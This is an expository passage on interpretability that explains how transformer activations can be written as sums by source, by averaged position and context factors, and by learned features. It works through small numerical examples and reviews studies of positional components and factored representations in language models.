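# Splitting neural activations into position, topic and residual: what linear decompositions can and cannot reveal

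## Activations and three ways to write them as sums

A linear decomposition of neural activations expresses the internal state of a neural network as a sum of simpler parts. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what networks compute and how, use such sums mostly on language models, the networks behind chat assistants. The internal states of these models are long lists of unlabelled numbers. A part can represent the piece of the network that produced it, a known property of the text, or a pattern that an algorithm found. These three kinds of sum have different guarantees, although much of the literature calls all of them linear.

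### Basic vocabulary

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The striker scored a late goal" is six tokens if each word counts as one. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that change them. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that layer. In BERT, a language model from 2018, an activation has 768 numbers. The invented examples below use two so that readers can check them by hand. A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane, and a list of 768 marks a point in a 768-dimensional space, so activations have directions and angles between them.

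Most current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of the (transformed) vectors of the tokens in the sequence, so it can bring information about "striker" to "goal". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately and applies a nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The network adds each component's output to the token's existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. If "goal" enters a layer as (1, 4), attention adds (3, −3) and the MLP adds (1, 2), then "goal" leaves the layer as (5, 3). This description of the transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

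The mean of a set of vectors is their average, entry by entry: the mean of (2, 0) and (4, 2) is (3, 1). The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the dot product of (5, 3) and (1, 4) is 5 + 12 = 17. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Angles depend on the units of the coordinates. Tripling the first entry turns these last two vectors into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are no longer at a right angle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a difference between two means can be defined without choosing units, whereas cosines and principal component analysis require that choice.

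Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at a right angle to it that has most of the remaining variation, and so on. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3.1) lie almost on a line, so the first principal direction is close to (1, 1), and one number per point describes them nearly completely. Ablation means removing a component of an activation, or a part of the network, and measuring how the output changes. If a model gives "goal" a probability of 60 per cent after "The striker scored a late", but only 20 per cent once a researcher has switched off one attention head, then that head mattered for the prediction.

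### One activation, three sums

In this example, the sentence above opens a football report, and the activation of its token "goal" is (5, 3). Each of the three sums below equals that vector.

| Split | Parts that add up to (5, 3) | What the parts depend on |
|---|---|---|
| By source | (1, 4) from the input + (3, −3) from attention + (1, 2) from the MLP | The network and this sentence |
| By labelled factor | (2, 2) overall mean + (1, −1) for sixth place + (2, 0) for football + (0, 2) left over | Also the sample of texts used for the averages |
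| By learned feature | 1 × (3, 1) for "football" + 2 × (1, 1) for "noun" | Also the algorithm and its training data |

The split by source is bookkeeping. After ℓ layers the residual stream is

h = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h₀ is the vector at the input and each other term is what one component added for this particular text. The sum is exact because the network itself computed the activation by adding these vectors. One can split it further, since the output of an attention module is the sum of the outputs of its heads.

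*How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) applied this split to BERT, writing each output vector as e = i + h + f + c. Here i comes from the input, h from all attention heads, f from all MLPs, and c mostly from constants the network learned to add. BERT also rescales the running vector after every component (layer normalisation), so each contribution must include every rescaling that follows it. With those included, the four parts added up to BERT's own vectors to within 10⁻⁷.

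To compare the parts, Mickus and colleagues took the dot product of each with the total and divided by the squared length of the total, giving shares that sum to 1. For the invented vector (5, 3), the squared length is 34, and the shares are 17/34 for the input, 6/34 for attention and 11/34 for the MLP. On almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament proceedings, the input's share was the largest at first and fell to 0.045 at the last layer. Attention's share averaged no more than 0.3 at any layer, while the MLPs' share was 0.4 or more across most layers. The constants made up as much as 23 per cent of the final vector. The order of operations probably explains some of the gap between MLPs and attention, since MLP outputs pass through fewer rescalings.

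A part can make up a large share of the vector and still be unhelpful for some tasks. A simple classifier given only f recovered hidden words with nearly 54 per cent accuracy, better than one given only h. But h alone was better than f alone for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word, and the full vector did better at this with f removed. The parts also depend on one another, because the rescaling depends on earlier parts and each MLP computes its output from the stream through a nonlinear function. Mickus and colleagues tried replacing the MLPs with the best-fitting linear maps, but these left 30 to 60 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

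The split by labelled factor starts from properties that the researcher already knows. The component for sixth place is the average activation of sixth tokens over many texts, minus the overall average. The component for the text or its topic is calculated the same way, and the residual term is whatever remains. This sum is also exact, but only because the residual term is defined as the remainder. A new sample of texts changes the averages and therefore the components, even if the network and the sentence stay the same. The residual term is unrelated to the residual stream. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, uses "residual" for a third quantity, the part of a layer's update that a map applied to each token separately fails to reproduce.

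The split by learned feature uses an algorithm, such as a sparse autoencoder, to search a large collection of activations for directions that can rebuild them. A researcher then looks at the texts in which each direction is strong and names it. The rebuilt activations are usually approximate.

The parts of one split need not match the parts of another. In BERT, the input term i combines the word's own vector with an encoding of its position, and every later head and MLP can use both. The position component at a late layer may therefore include contributions from many heads and MLPs. The output of a single head may also vary with both position and topic, so knowing which head produced a vector is not enough to determine what information the vector carries.

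### The linear representation hypothesis

Averages and learned directions are informative to the extent that properties of a text correspond to vectors in some regular way. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that they do. It grew out of a 2013 finding that the word vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the hypothesis its current wording. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

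The weak form holds for a property if a linear probe can read that property from the activation. The probe takes the dot product of the activation with a direction w, perhaps adds a constant, and the result shows whether the property is present. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines a weak linear representation by a flat boundary that separates the activations of texts with the property from those of texts without it.

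The strong form concerns composition. It states that an activation is approximately

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is a fixed direction that belongs to one property and each α measures how strongly this text has the property. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the hypothesis in this form, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds that only a few of the α differ from zero for any one text. Any vector is trivially a sum of its own coordinates, so the content of the claim lies elsewhere: two properties together must produce the sum of their vectors, and more of a property must produce a longer vector. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates this additive behaviour from the claim that each property occupies a single dimension, and considers the additive behaviour the more important of the two.

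Lee and colleagues, following a 2024 essay by Smith, use "weak hypothesis" for the claim that some features have linear directions and "strong hypothesis" for the claim that all of them do, but these labels are not standard.

Even in two dimensions, the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction that the property adds. In the table, "football" has the direction (3, 1) and "noun" has (1, 1), which are far from perpendicular. The dot product of the activation with (0.5, −0.5) is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, exactly the strength of "football", because (0.5, −0.5) is perpendicular to the "noun" direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes this point with "cat" and "happy", and also shows that the strong form does not guarantee the weak one. Suppose three properties have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most one is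 present at a time. The activation then identifies the property, but no dot product can give 1 for the third property and 0 for the other two, since its value on (1, 1) is the sum of its values on (1, 0) and (0, 1). In general, if at most k of m properties are present at once, the number of dimensions a layer needs grows roughly like k log(m/k) when any method of reading is allowed. With linear probes, it grows nearly with the square of k.

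The evidence is mixed and depends on the property. Lee and colleagues list sentiment, grammatical gender and the latitude and longitude of places among the properties for which studies found linear directions. They also cite two counterexamples to the claim that every feature has one, a recurrent network that stores token position in concentric shells and the days of the week, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found arranged in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, but the component in its plane can still be added to the rest of the activation, so the circle is consistent with Olah's additive reading. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can arise when a network compresses features that each have one direction.

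How the researcher defines the property also matters. Probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, regard the hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

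### Why the running sum settles neither form

The residual stream is a sum, but this does not imply that activations are sums of meaningful directions, because the split by source holds whatever the components compute. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University computer science page, points out that even a network without a residual stream has such a split, with weight 1 on the latest layer and weight 0 on all earlier layers.

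For the weak form, suppose that one head adds (1, 0) when the text mentions a striker and another adds (0, 1) when it mentions a goalkeeper. Every activation h is an exact sum of the two outputs, but no direction w lets us read off whether the text mentions exactly one of the two players. The score w·h + c would have to be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is impossible because the scores within each pair add up to the same total, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which cannot be both positive and negative.

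Suppose an MLP adds (1, 0) for a text about football, (0, 1) for a text about snow, and (−2, 3) for a text about a football match in the snow. The split by source is still exact, but the strong form predicts (1, 1) for the match in the snow. Counting "football in the snow" as a third property with its own vector (−3, 2) could correct this prediction, and *Toy Models of Superposition* accepts that linearity depends on what one takes the features to be. But if every combination may have its own vector, the hypothesis rules out very little.

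A finer split by source looks more promising. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, plus a constant, so it has the same structure as the strong form. But the weights don't necessarily measure properties. Barez and colleagues review findings that single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

The same gap appears when someone edits an activation. Suppose the stream holds the number 1, and the next component adds the amount by which the stream exceeds 2. The component adds nothing, so the total is 1. If a researcher adds 3 to the stream, it holds 4, the component adds 2, and the total is 6. The edit of 3 has changed the total by 5. Later layers recompute their contributions from the edited stream, so the old sum no longer applies. Additive edits often work roughly as intended in real models, and the Columbia note suggests that residual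 connections may make functions of this kind easier to learn. But the success of these edits is an experimental finding about trained networks, so researchers have to test it for each method.

### What separable factors would offer

A model would be much easier to understand if its activations split into separate factors. With 1,000 positions and 1,000 topics there are a million combinations, but if the effects of position and topic add, 2,000 vectors and an overall mean describe them all, including combinations no one has observed. A researcher could follow the topic of a text through the layers without interference from position, or remove the topic and check that the model still tracks word order. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the ideal case disentanglement, in which the directions are at right angles, so changing one leaves the others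 unchanged. It also notes that in practice directions can drift from layer to layer and are rarely at perfect right angles.

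## The decomposition into position, context and residual

The simplest way to look for separate factors is to take averages. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, did this with two factors, the position of a token and the sequence it belongs to. They ran C sequences of T tokens each through a transformer and collected the activations at one layer. If h_{c,t} is the activation of the token at position t in sequence c, their decomposition is

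h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

with

- μ = (1/CT) Σ_{c,t} h_{c,t}, the average of all the activations,
- pos_t = (1/C) Σ_c h_{c,t} − μ, the average at position t minus the overall average,
- ctx_c = (1/T) Σ_t h_{c,t} − μ, the average over sequence c minus the overall average,
- resid_{c,t} = h_{c,t} − μ − pos_t − ctx_c, the remainder.

Each part is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and every layer has its own decomposition. The position component depends only on the position, and the context component only on the sequence. Song and Zhong call the two sets of components the positional basis and the context basis. Neither is a basis in the mathematical sense, because the vectors in each set are deviations from a mean and add up to zero, so each can be computed from the others.

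"Context" here means the whole sequence, including the tokens after position t, because ctx_c is an average over all positions. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activation at position 5 cannot depend on the token at position 6. If a text moves from football to the weather halfway through, its context component contains some of both topics, and the residual terms contain each half's difference from the average.

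The formula has the same form as two-way analysis of variance, a statistical method for experiments with two factors. In a trial of several fertilisers in several fields, for example, the method writes each crop yield as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the fertiliser, an effect of the field and a remainder. In Song and Zhong's version, positions and sequences take the place of fertilisers and fields, and the measured outcome is a vector. A crop trial can repeat each combination of fertiliser and field to separate a true interaction from chance variation, but each combination of sequence and position occurs only once, so the residual mixes interactions with everything else that distinguishes one token from another.

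### An identity that holds for any numbers

Because the residual term is the remainder, the four parts always add up to the activation. For example, four digits typed at random might be 9 and 2 in the first sequence and 1 and 4 in the second. Their mean is 4. The position components are 1 and −1, the context components are 1.5 and −1.5, and the residual terms are 2.5, −2.5, −2.5 and 2.5. The first digit is 4 + 1 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 9, and the other three sums are also exact. These digits have no topic or meaningful order, so an exact sum is no evidence that a network separates position from topic.

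The evidence must come from something the formula does not guarantee, such as the size of the residual terms. If they were all zero, the activations would follow the parallelogram rule h₂₂ = h₁₂ + h₂₁ − h₁₁ for any two sequences and any two positions. One could then predict the activation at a new combination of sequence and position from the other three. For the digits, the rule predicts 2 + 1 − 9 = −6, but the actual digit is 4.

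Here is an example with vectors of two numbers. The first index is the sequence and the second is the position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | h₁₁ = (3, 1) | h₁₂ = (5, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Sequence 2 | h₂₁ = (3, 5) | h₂₂ = (5, 9) | (4, 7) |
| Average | (3, 3) | (5, 5) | μ = (4, 4) |

Subtracting μ from the averages in the bottom row gives pos₁ = (−1, −1) and pos₂ = (1, 1), and subtracting it from those in the right-hand column gives ctx₁ = (0, −3) and ctx₂ = (0, 3). The residual terms are (0, 1) for h₁₁ and h₂₂ and (0, −1) for the other two. Adding the terms for h₂₂ gives (4, 4) + (1, 1) + (0, 3) + (0, 1) = (5, 9). The parallelogram rule predicts (5, 5) for h₂₂, which is off by (0, 4). The decomposition spreads this error evenly over the four residual terms.

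Each component's contribution is the sum of the squared lengths of its vectors over the four activations. Position contributes 4 × 2 = 8, context 4 × 9 = 36 and the residual terms 4 × 1 = 4, for a total of 48. The activations deviate from the mean by (−1, −3), (1, −3), (−1, 1) and (1, 5), and the squared lengths of these deviations, 10, 10, 2 and 26, also add up to 48. Position therefore has a variance share of 8/48, or about 17 per cent, context has 75 per cent and the residual terms have about 8 per cent.

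### Two senses of orthogonality

The shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, just as the squares of a right-angled triangle's two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest side. However, the position and context components are not at right angles. The cosine of the angle between (1, 1) and (0, 3) is 3/(√2 × 3) ≈ 0.71, so the angle is 45 degrees.

The shares add up for a different reason. When one squares the length of pos_t + ctx_c, the result contains the cross term 2 pos_t · ctx_c, and the shares are additive if these cross terms cancel over the whole table. They always do, because

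Σ_{c,t} pos_t · ctx_c = (Σ_t pos_t) · (Σ_c ctx_c) = 0 · 0 = 0.

In the example, the four dot products are 3, −3, −3 and 3, which are individually nonzero but sum to zero. The cross terms with the residual terms cancel in the same way, since the residual terms sum to zero along every row and every column. Simple averages guarantee this cancellation only if the table is complete, meaning that every sequence has a token at every position. It may fail if some texts are shorter than others.

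Statisticians also call this cancellation orthogonality, but it differs from geometric orthogonality, where each pos_t is at a right angle to each ctx_c in activation space. The cancellation follows from the averaging, so it holds for the random digits too. Geometric orthogonality is an empirical finding about a particular network and can't be determined from the variance shares. If the position components in the example were (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), with everything else unchanged, the contributions would still be 8, 36 and 4, but position and context would be perpendicular.

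Averaging is also linear, so the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The residual stream is a running sum, so its position component at any layer equals the position component of the input plus those of all the outputs added so far. Researchers can therefore investigate which heads write the positional signal. Song and Zhong use a similar property to split attention scores into positional and other terms.

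### Layer 0 of GPT-2

At one point in GPT-2 the true factors are known. The model has learned one vector for each position, and it adds this vector to the token's own vector before the first layer, as Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, explain. At this point, which Song and Zhong call layer 0, the activation is exactly a word vector plus a position vector p_t (taking each token as a word). With this sum in place of h_{c,t}, the formulas give

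- pos_t = (p_t − average position vector) + (average word vector at position t − overall average word vector),
- ctx_c = average word vector in sequence c − overall average word vector,
- resid_{c,t} = the token's word vector − average word vector in sequence c − average word vector at position t + overall average word vector.

Suppose the sample consists of two texts, "match goal" and "snow ice". The word vectors are (4, 1) for "match", (4, −1) for "goal", (−4, −1) for "snow" and (−4, 1) for "ice", and the position vectors are (0, 3) and (0, −3). Adding the word and position vectors gives the activations, which are (4, 4) and (4, −4) for the first text and (−4, 2) and (−4, −2) for the second. The decomposition recovers the position vectors exactly. The context components are (4, 0) for the football text and (−4, 0) for the winter text. The residuals distinguish the two words within each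 text: they are (0, 1) for "match" and "ice" and (0, −1) for "goal" and "snow".

The context component at layer 0 is therefore an average word vector. Word order doesn't affect it, so "goal match" and "match goal" have the same context component. If the context components of several football reports lie close together at this layer, this is because the reports share vocabulary, since the network has not yet computed anything from the combination of words.

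The residual term carries the identity of the word. At layer 0, the network has only added a word vector and a position vector, so nothing interacts. The residual is still not zero, because the decomposition's two factors are position and sequence, and it leaves out the word as a third. A large residual therefore does not by itself show that the network combines position and topic in a complicated way.

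The position component can also be affected by the words in the texts. If the first text is "goal match" instead, the activations at position 1 are (4, 2) and (−4, 2), and the position component changes from (0, 3) to (0, 2), although the network's position vectors have not changed. With only two texts, the effects of the words at position 1 do not average out. If the words at a given position vary independently from text to text, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. With 6,400 texts, it is 1/80 of the typical deviation of a single word vector from the mean.

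Comparing occurrences of the same word at different positions can isolate the effect of position without averaging over different words. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses this comparison for the attention heads that read layer 0 of GPT-2. For a given word, the vectors these heads pass on vary only because of the position vectors. This comparison does not work in the same way for Gemma-2, a more recent model that keeps absolute position out of the vectors its heads pass on.

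At later layers nobody knows the true factors in advance. The layer-0 vectors remain in the sum, but they soon become a small part of it. Song and Zhong fed GPT-2 a sequence of 512 random tokens and found that the average length of the activations grew about 11-fold from layer 0 to layer 1 and 110-fold by the final layer. The cosine between the activations at layer 0 and those at any later layer was close to zero. Song and Zhong conclude that residual connections cannot explain why the positional pattern looks similar from layer to layer. The cosines are weak evidence for this because they compare whole activations. Even if a layer-0 vector were carried forward unchanged, its cosine with an activation 11 times as long would be only about 0.09, assuming everything added to it were perpendicular.

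### What Song and Zhong measured

Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to four published models. GPT-2 and BERT each have 12 layers and add a learned position vector at the input. The other two, BLOOM and Llama 2, have no position vectors and supply position inside the attention heads. The 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two tokens as the distance between them grows. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Position then affects the comparison only through the distance between the tokens. Song and Zhong also trained a small model on Shakespeare.

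The texts came from OpenWebText (a collection of web pages), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and GitHub (computer code). The main measurements used 6,400 sequences, and the sequences for the four published models were 512 tokens long. Song and Zhong left out the first token of each sequence because it attracts a large share of attention and distorts the measurements. The results below are averages over each model's layers.

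| Model and texts | Rank estimate of pos | Relative norm of pos | ctx similarity between clusters | ctx similarity within clusters | pos–ctx similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenWebText | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.051 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.039 |
| BERT, OpenWebText | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.046 |
| BERT, WikiText | 12.6 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.043 |
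| BLOOM, OpenWebText | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.158 |
| BLOOM, WikiText | 10.0 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.148 |
| Llama 2, OpenWebText | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.190 |
| Llama 2, WikiText | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.316 |
| Llama 2, GitHub | 8.7 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.189 |

The rank estimate is the number of directions in which the position components vary by more than noise would explain. About ten directions were enough in every model, although hundreds of position vectors could spread over hundreds of dimensions. In most models the vectors trace a smooth curve, often a spiral. The low rank does not seem to depend on ordinary text, since BLOOM had a rank estimate of 10.4 on sequences of randomly drawn tokens.

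The relative norm is a ratio of two operator norms, so it shouldn't be read as a share of variance. The operator norm of a collection of vectors measures their spread along the direction in which they spread most. It is the square root of the sum of their squared projections onto that direction. Song and Zhong divide the operator norm of the position components by that of the activations after subtracting μ. In the worked example above, this ratio is √(8/44.4) ≈ 0.42, while position's share of the variance is 0.17. The gap can be far larger in high dimensions. Suppose that position alone varies along one direction, with variance 9, while words and topics vary along 100 other directions, with variance 1 in each. The relative norm of position is then 1, but its variance share is 9/109, or about 8 per cent. GPT-2's value of 0.84 therefore means that the largest spread of the position components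 along any one direction is 84 per cent of the largest spread of the activations. Position's share of the variance could be much smaller.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* points out that a probe can easily decode a 20-dimensional positional component from an activation even when that component contributes little variance.

The relative norm also changes across layers, which the averages do not show. In GPT-2 on OpenWebText, it is 1.000 at layer 0, just after the model adds the position vectors, and 0.974 at layer 8. It then falls steeply, to 0.075 at the final output. BLOOM and Llama 2 have no position vectors at layer 0, so their true position component there is zero. Their measured values on OpenWebText, 0.012 and 0.038 respectively, indicate how large the estimate can be when positions differ only in the choice of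 texts. In Llama 2 on WikiText, the value is 0.034 at layer 0 and between 0.06 and 0.08 at most later layers. This signal is much weaker than GPT-2's, and one should not treat the two as the same finding.

In GPT-2 on OpenWebText, the context components formed clear clusters, with an average cosine of 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. The clusters were less distinct for Llama 2 on WikiText, where the cosines were 0.60 and 0.47. Song and Zhong describe these clusters as topics. But when they plotted the similarities of sequences from four documents (32 from each for GPT-2), the clusters corresponded exactly to the documents. Passages from one document share a topic, but they also share an author, a style, a set of names and perhaps a format. To separate topic from document, one would need to take several documents on each topic and check whether sequences cluster by topic across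 documents.

### How close to orthogonal?

The last column of the table shows how close the position and context components are to orthogonal. In GPT-2 and BERT, their cosine similarity is about 0.05 (an angle of 87 degrees), which Song and Zhong compare with a random baseline of about 0.1. In Llama 2, the values range from 0.19 to 0.32, well above the baseline, and the highest corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees. They also vary widely between layers, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.27. These data therefore support near-orthogonality in GPT-2 and BERT, but not in transformers generally.

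Even for GPT-2, the interpretation depends on how the measure is defined. The paper's text defines it as the largest absolute cosine over all pairs of a position and a context component, but the caption of the results table describes an average. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the absolute cosine averages about 0.03, and the largest among 16,384 pairs (128 positions and 128 sequences) is about 0.15. A value of 0.05 would therefore be far below chance as a maximum but slightly above chance as an average. Averaging signed cosines would not help, because positive and negative values tend to cancel, as in the worked example, where they average to zero despite the angle of 45 degrees. The Llama 2 values are above chance under either definition, since random directions in its 4,096 dimensions are even closer to perpendicular.

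Zhong returned to this problem in a later paper, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026). The paper notes that a random subspace in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to any fixed low-dimensional one, so a small overlap is weak evidence on its own. It compares the overlap in its models with that of random subspaces, and also tests whether removing the subspace harms the predictions. Song and Zhong's figures would be more convincing with a similar comparison.

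### Later work on averaged positional vectors

Song and Zhong's results date from 2023 and 2024 and cover models released between 2018 and 2023. Later studies have applied the positional average to other models, most of which use RoPE, which is now the dominant choice in openly available models.

*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the closest follow-up. They averaged activations over 32,000 text samples and called μ + pos_t the positional vector and everything else the semantic vector, without separating out the context component. Their models were variants of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) that they trained further with RoPE, ALiBi or no position encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors, but by the seventh layer the vectors differed at all positions.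 So a model without explicit position encoding can build up a positional component from the order in which tokens attend to one another.

One experiment by Dong and colleagues is good evidence that such averages can reflect real positional information. In some model variants, each token could attend only to the previous 512 tokens. Information about the start of the text can then travel at most 512 positions further with each layer, and tokens beyond that range should all have the same positional vector. They counted the distinct positional vectors at each layer and found that the number grew by about 512 per layer, as expected from the architecture.

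Dong and colleagues also deleted parts of the first four tokens' vectors inside the attention modules and measured perplexity, which reflects prediction error on text. In the model without position encoding, deleting the positional vectors raised perplexity from 7.56 to more than 1,000, while deleting the semantic vectors raised it only to 8.20. In the RoPE model, deleting the positional vectors raised perplexity less, from 6.06 to 12.28. But deleting only pos_t and leaving μ in place raised it to more than 1,000. The damage evidently depends on what remains in the vector as well as on what is deleted, so these numbers are not a simple measure of how much the model needs position. Dong and colleagues also note that they relied mainly on small models they had trained themselves.

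Ning and colleagues averaged the activations of a GPT-2 model and the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMa over passages from old books. GPT-2 showed a clear positional curve in every pair of the six principal directions they plotted. In LLaMa, which uses RoPE, the first positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later positions, and this pattern disappeared in the later principal directions. They averaged over only 64 passages, so some of the cloud may be noise. Ning and colleagues leave open whether RoPE causes the tail or whether the outputs of attention heads become more alike as there are more previous tokens.

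The second explanation needs no position encoding. Suppose a head gives equal weight to all tokens so far, and every text begins with the same start token, whose vector is v. This token contributes v to the output at position 1, v/2 at position 2 and v/100 at position 100. Averaging over texts then produces a position component that changes quickly at first and hardly at all later, much like a tail and a cloud.

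Experiments on newer models support a mechanism of this kind, though they did not average activations. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) studied models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, all of which use RoPE. They measured how much absolute position helps predict attention scores once the distance between the two tokens is known. The effect appeared in all three families, mostly in the first 25 or so positions. Ruscio and colleagues attribute part of it to the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so that the number of tokens sharing the attention depends on position. They attribute the rest to position-dependent content in the residual stream. Replacing the start token's vector in a Llama model removed 40 per cent of this second part at early positions. An earlier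 paper, *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024), found single coordinates of the activation that rise or fall steadily with position, and also attributed them mainly to the causal mask.

These studies all found that models without position vectors can still have a positional component, at least near the start of a text. None of them repeats Song and Zhong's comparison of position with context, so they don't directly replicate the cosines in the table on newer models.

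Yan and colleagues changed the factors instead. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences, such as the rolls of one of three loaded dice, and wrote each activation as the average at its position plus one vector for the hidden task (which die) and one for the current token. Each combination of task and token occurred many times, so they could measure interactions separately from other variation. At the end of the sequence, task and token together explained more than 91 per cent of the variance at every layer they reported. The additive formula leaves out the interaction between task and token. For the dice, this interaction made up at most 1.3 per cent of the explained variance. For a second kind of sequence, in which the probabilities of the next token depend on both the task and the current token, it rose from under 0.1 per cent of the explained variance at layer 0 to 51 per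 cent at the last layer.

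## Why a network might keep factors separate

The argument for expecting additive factors in a language model has three premises. Text has parts that vary independently, such as topic and tone. Storing these parts separately takes far fewer dimensions than storing every combination. Later layers can read each part without interference from the rest. If these premises are true, training should produce activations that are sums of separate components, and averages such as pos_t and ctx_c might recover them.

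### What separate storage saves

To predict the next token, a model has to estimate properties of the text that no single token reveals. Suppose a text is about either football or the weather, and its tone is either formal or casual. After a few words, the probability of football is p and, independently, the probability of a formal tone is q. Storing the two factors separately takes two dimensions, one for p and one for q. Storing them jointly requires the probability of each combination: pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). These add up to 1, so three of them determine the fourth, and joint storage takes three dimensions.

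As the number of factors grows, storing them jointly takes many more dimensions than storing them separately. If factor n has d_n possible values, separate storage takes Σ(d_n − 1) dimensions and joint storage takes Πd_n − 1. For five factors with four values each, separate storage takes 5 × 3 = 15 dimensions and joint storage takes 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023. For ten such factors, separate storage takes 30 and joint storage takes more than a million.

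Separate storage is additive because it sums a vector that depends on p and a vector that depends on q, but joint storage contains the product pq, which is not additive. If p and q can each be 0.2 or 0.8, this product is 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 or 0.64. Under the parallelogram rule, the last value would be 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.28. A network with joint storage would therefore show an interaction between topic and tone even if the two were independent in the text.

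### When separate storage loses nothing

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, worked out when the separate form is as good as the joint one. Their condition is conditional independence. Each token x changes the joint probabilities through a matrix T^(x), and the condition is that this matrix splits into one matrix per factor:

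T^(x) = T₁^(x) ⊗ T₂^(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N^(x).

The tensor product symbol ⊗ means here that T₁ acts only on the probabilities of the first factor, T₂ only on those of the second, and so on. If the joint probabilities are products of each factor's probabilities before the first token, they remain products after every token, so the separate lists of probabilities are enough for prediction.

This differs from the premise that the parts vary independently. Independence is not sufficient. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and tells us only that they match. The coins are now both heads or both tails, with probability ½ each, but a separate list of probabilities for each coin still gives heads ½, as it did before the message. The separate lists therefore lose everything the message contained. Independence is also not necessary, because one factor may influence another as long as the tokens reveal enough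 for an observer to update each factor separately.

### A test with five hidden factors

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn the separate form, using artificial sequences generated by five hidden processes that run side by side. Three are copies of Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the symbol of its new state with probability 0.6, or either of the other symbols with probability 0.2 each. The remaining two processes are copies of Bloch Walk, a process from quantum theory that emits one of four symbols. An observer must track two free numbers per process, so the separate form takes 10 dimensions and the joint form takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

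At each step, the five symbols form a single token, one of 3³ × 4² = 432 possibilities. The network receives only the token's number, such as 347, which does not indicate that the token stands for five symbols.

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variance in a four-layer transformer's activations. After training, it took 11. The joint form would have needed 135, more than the 120 entries in these activations, but networks with 480 entries gave similar results, so a shortage of entries cannot be the explanation. The training objective didn't penalise extra dimensions either. If compactness matters, it must matter in some other way, perhaps because training finds compact solutions sooner.

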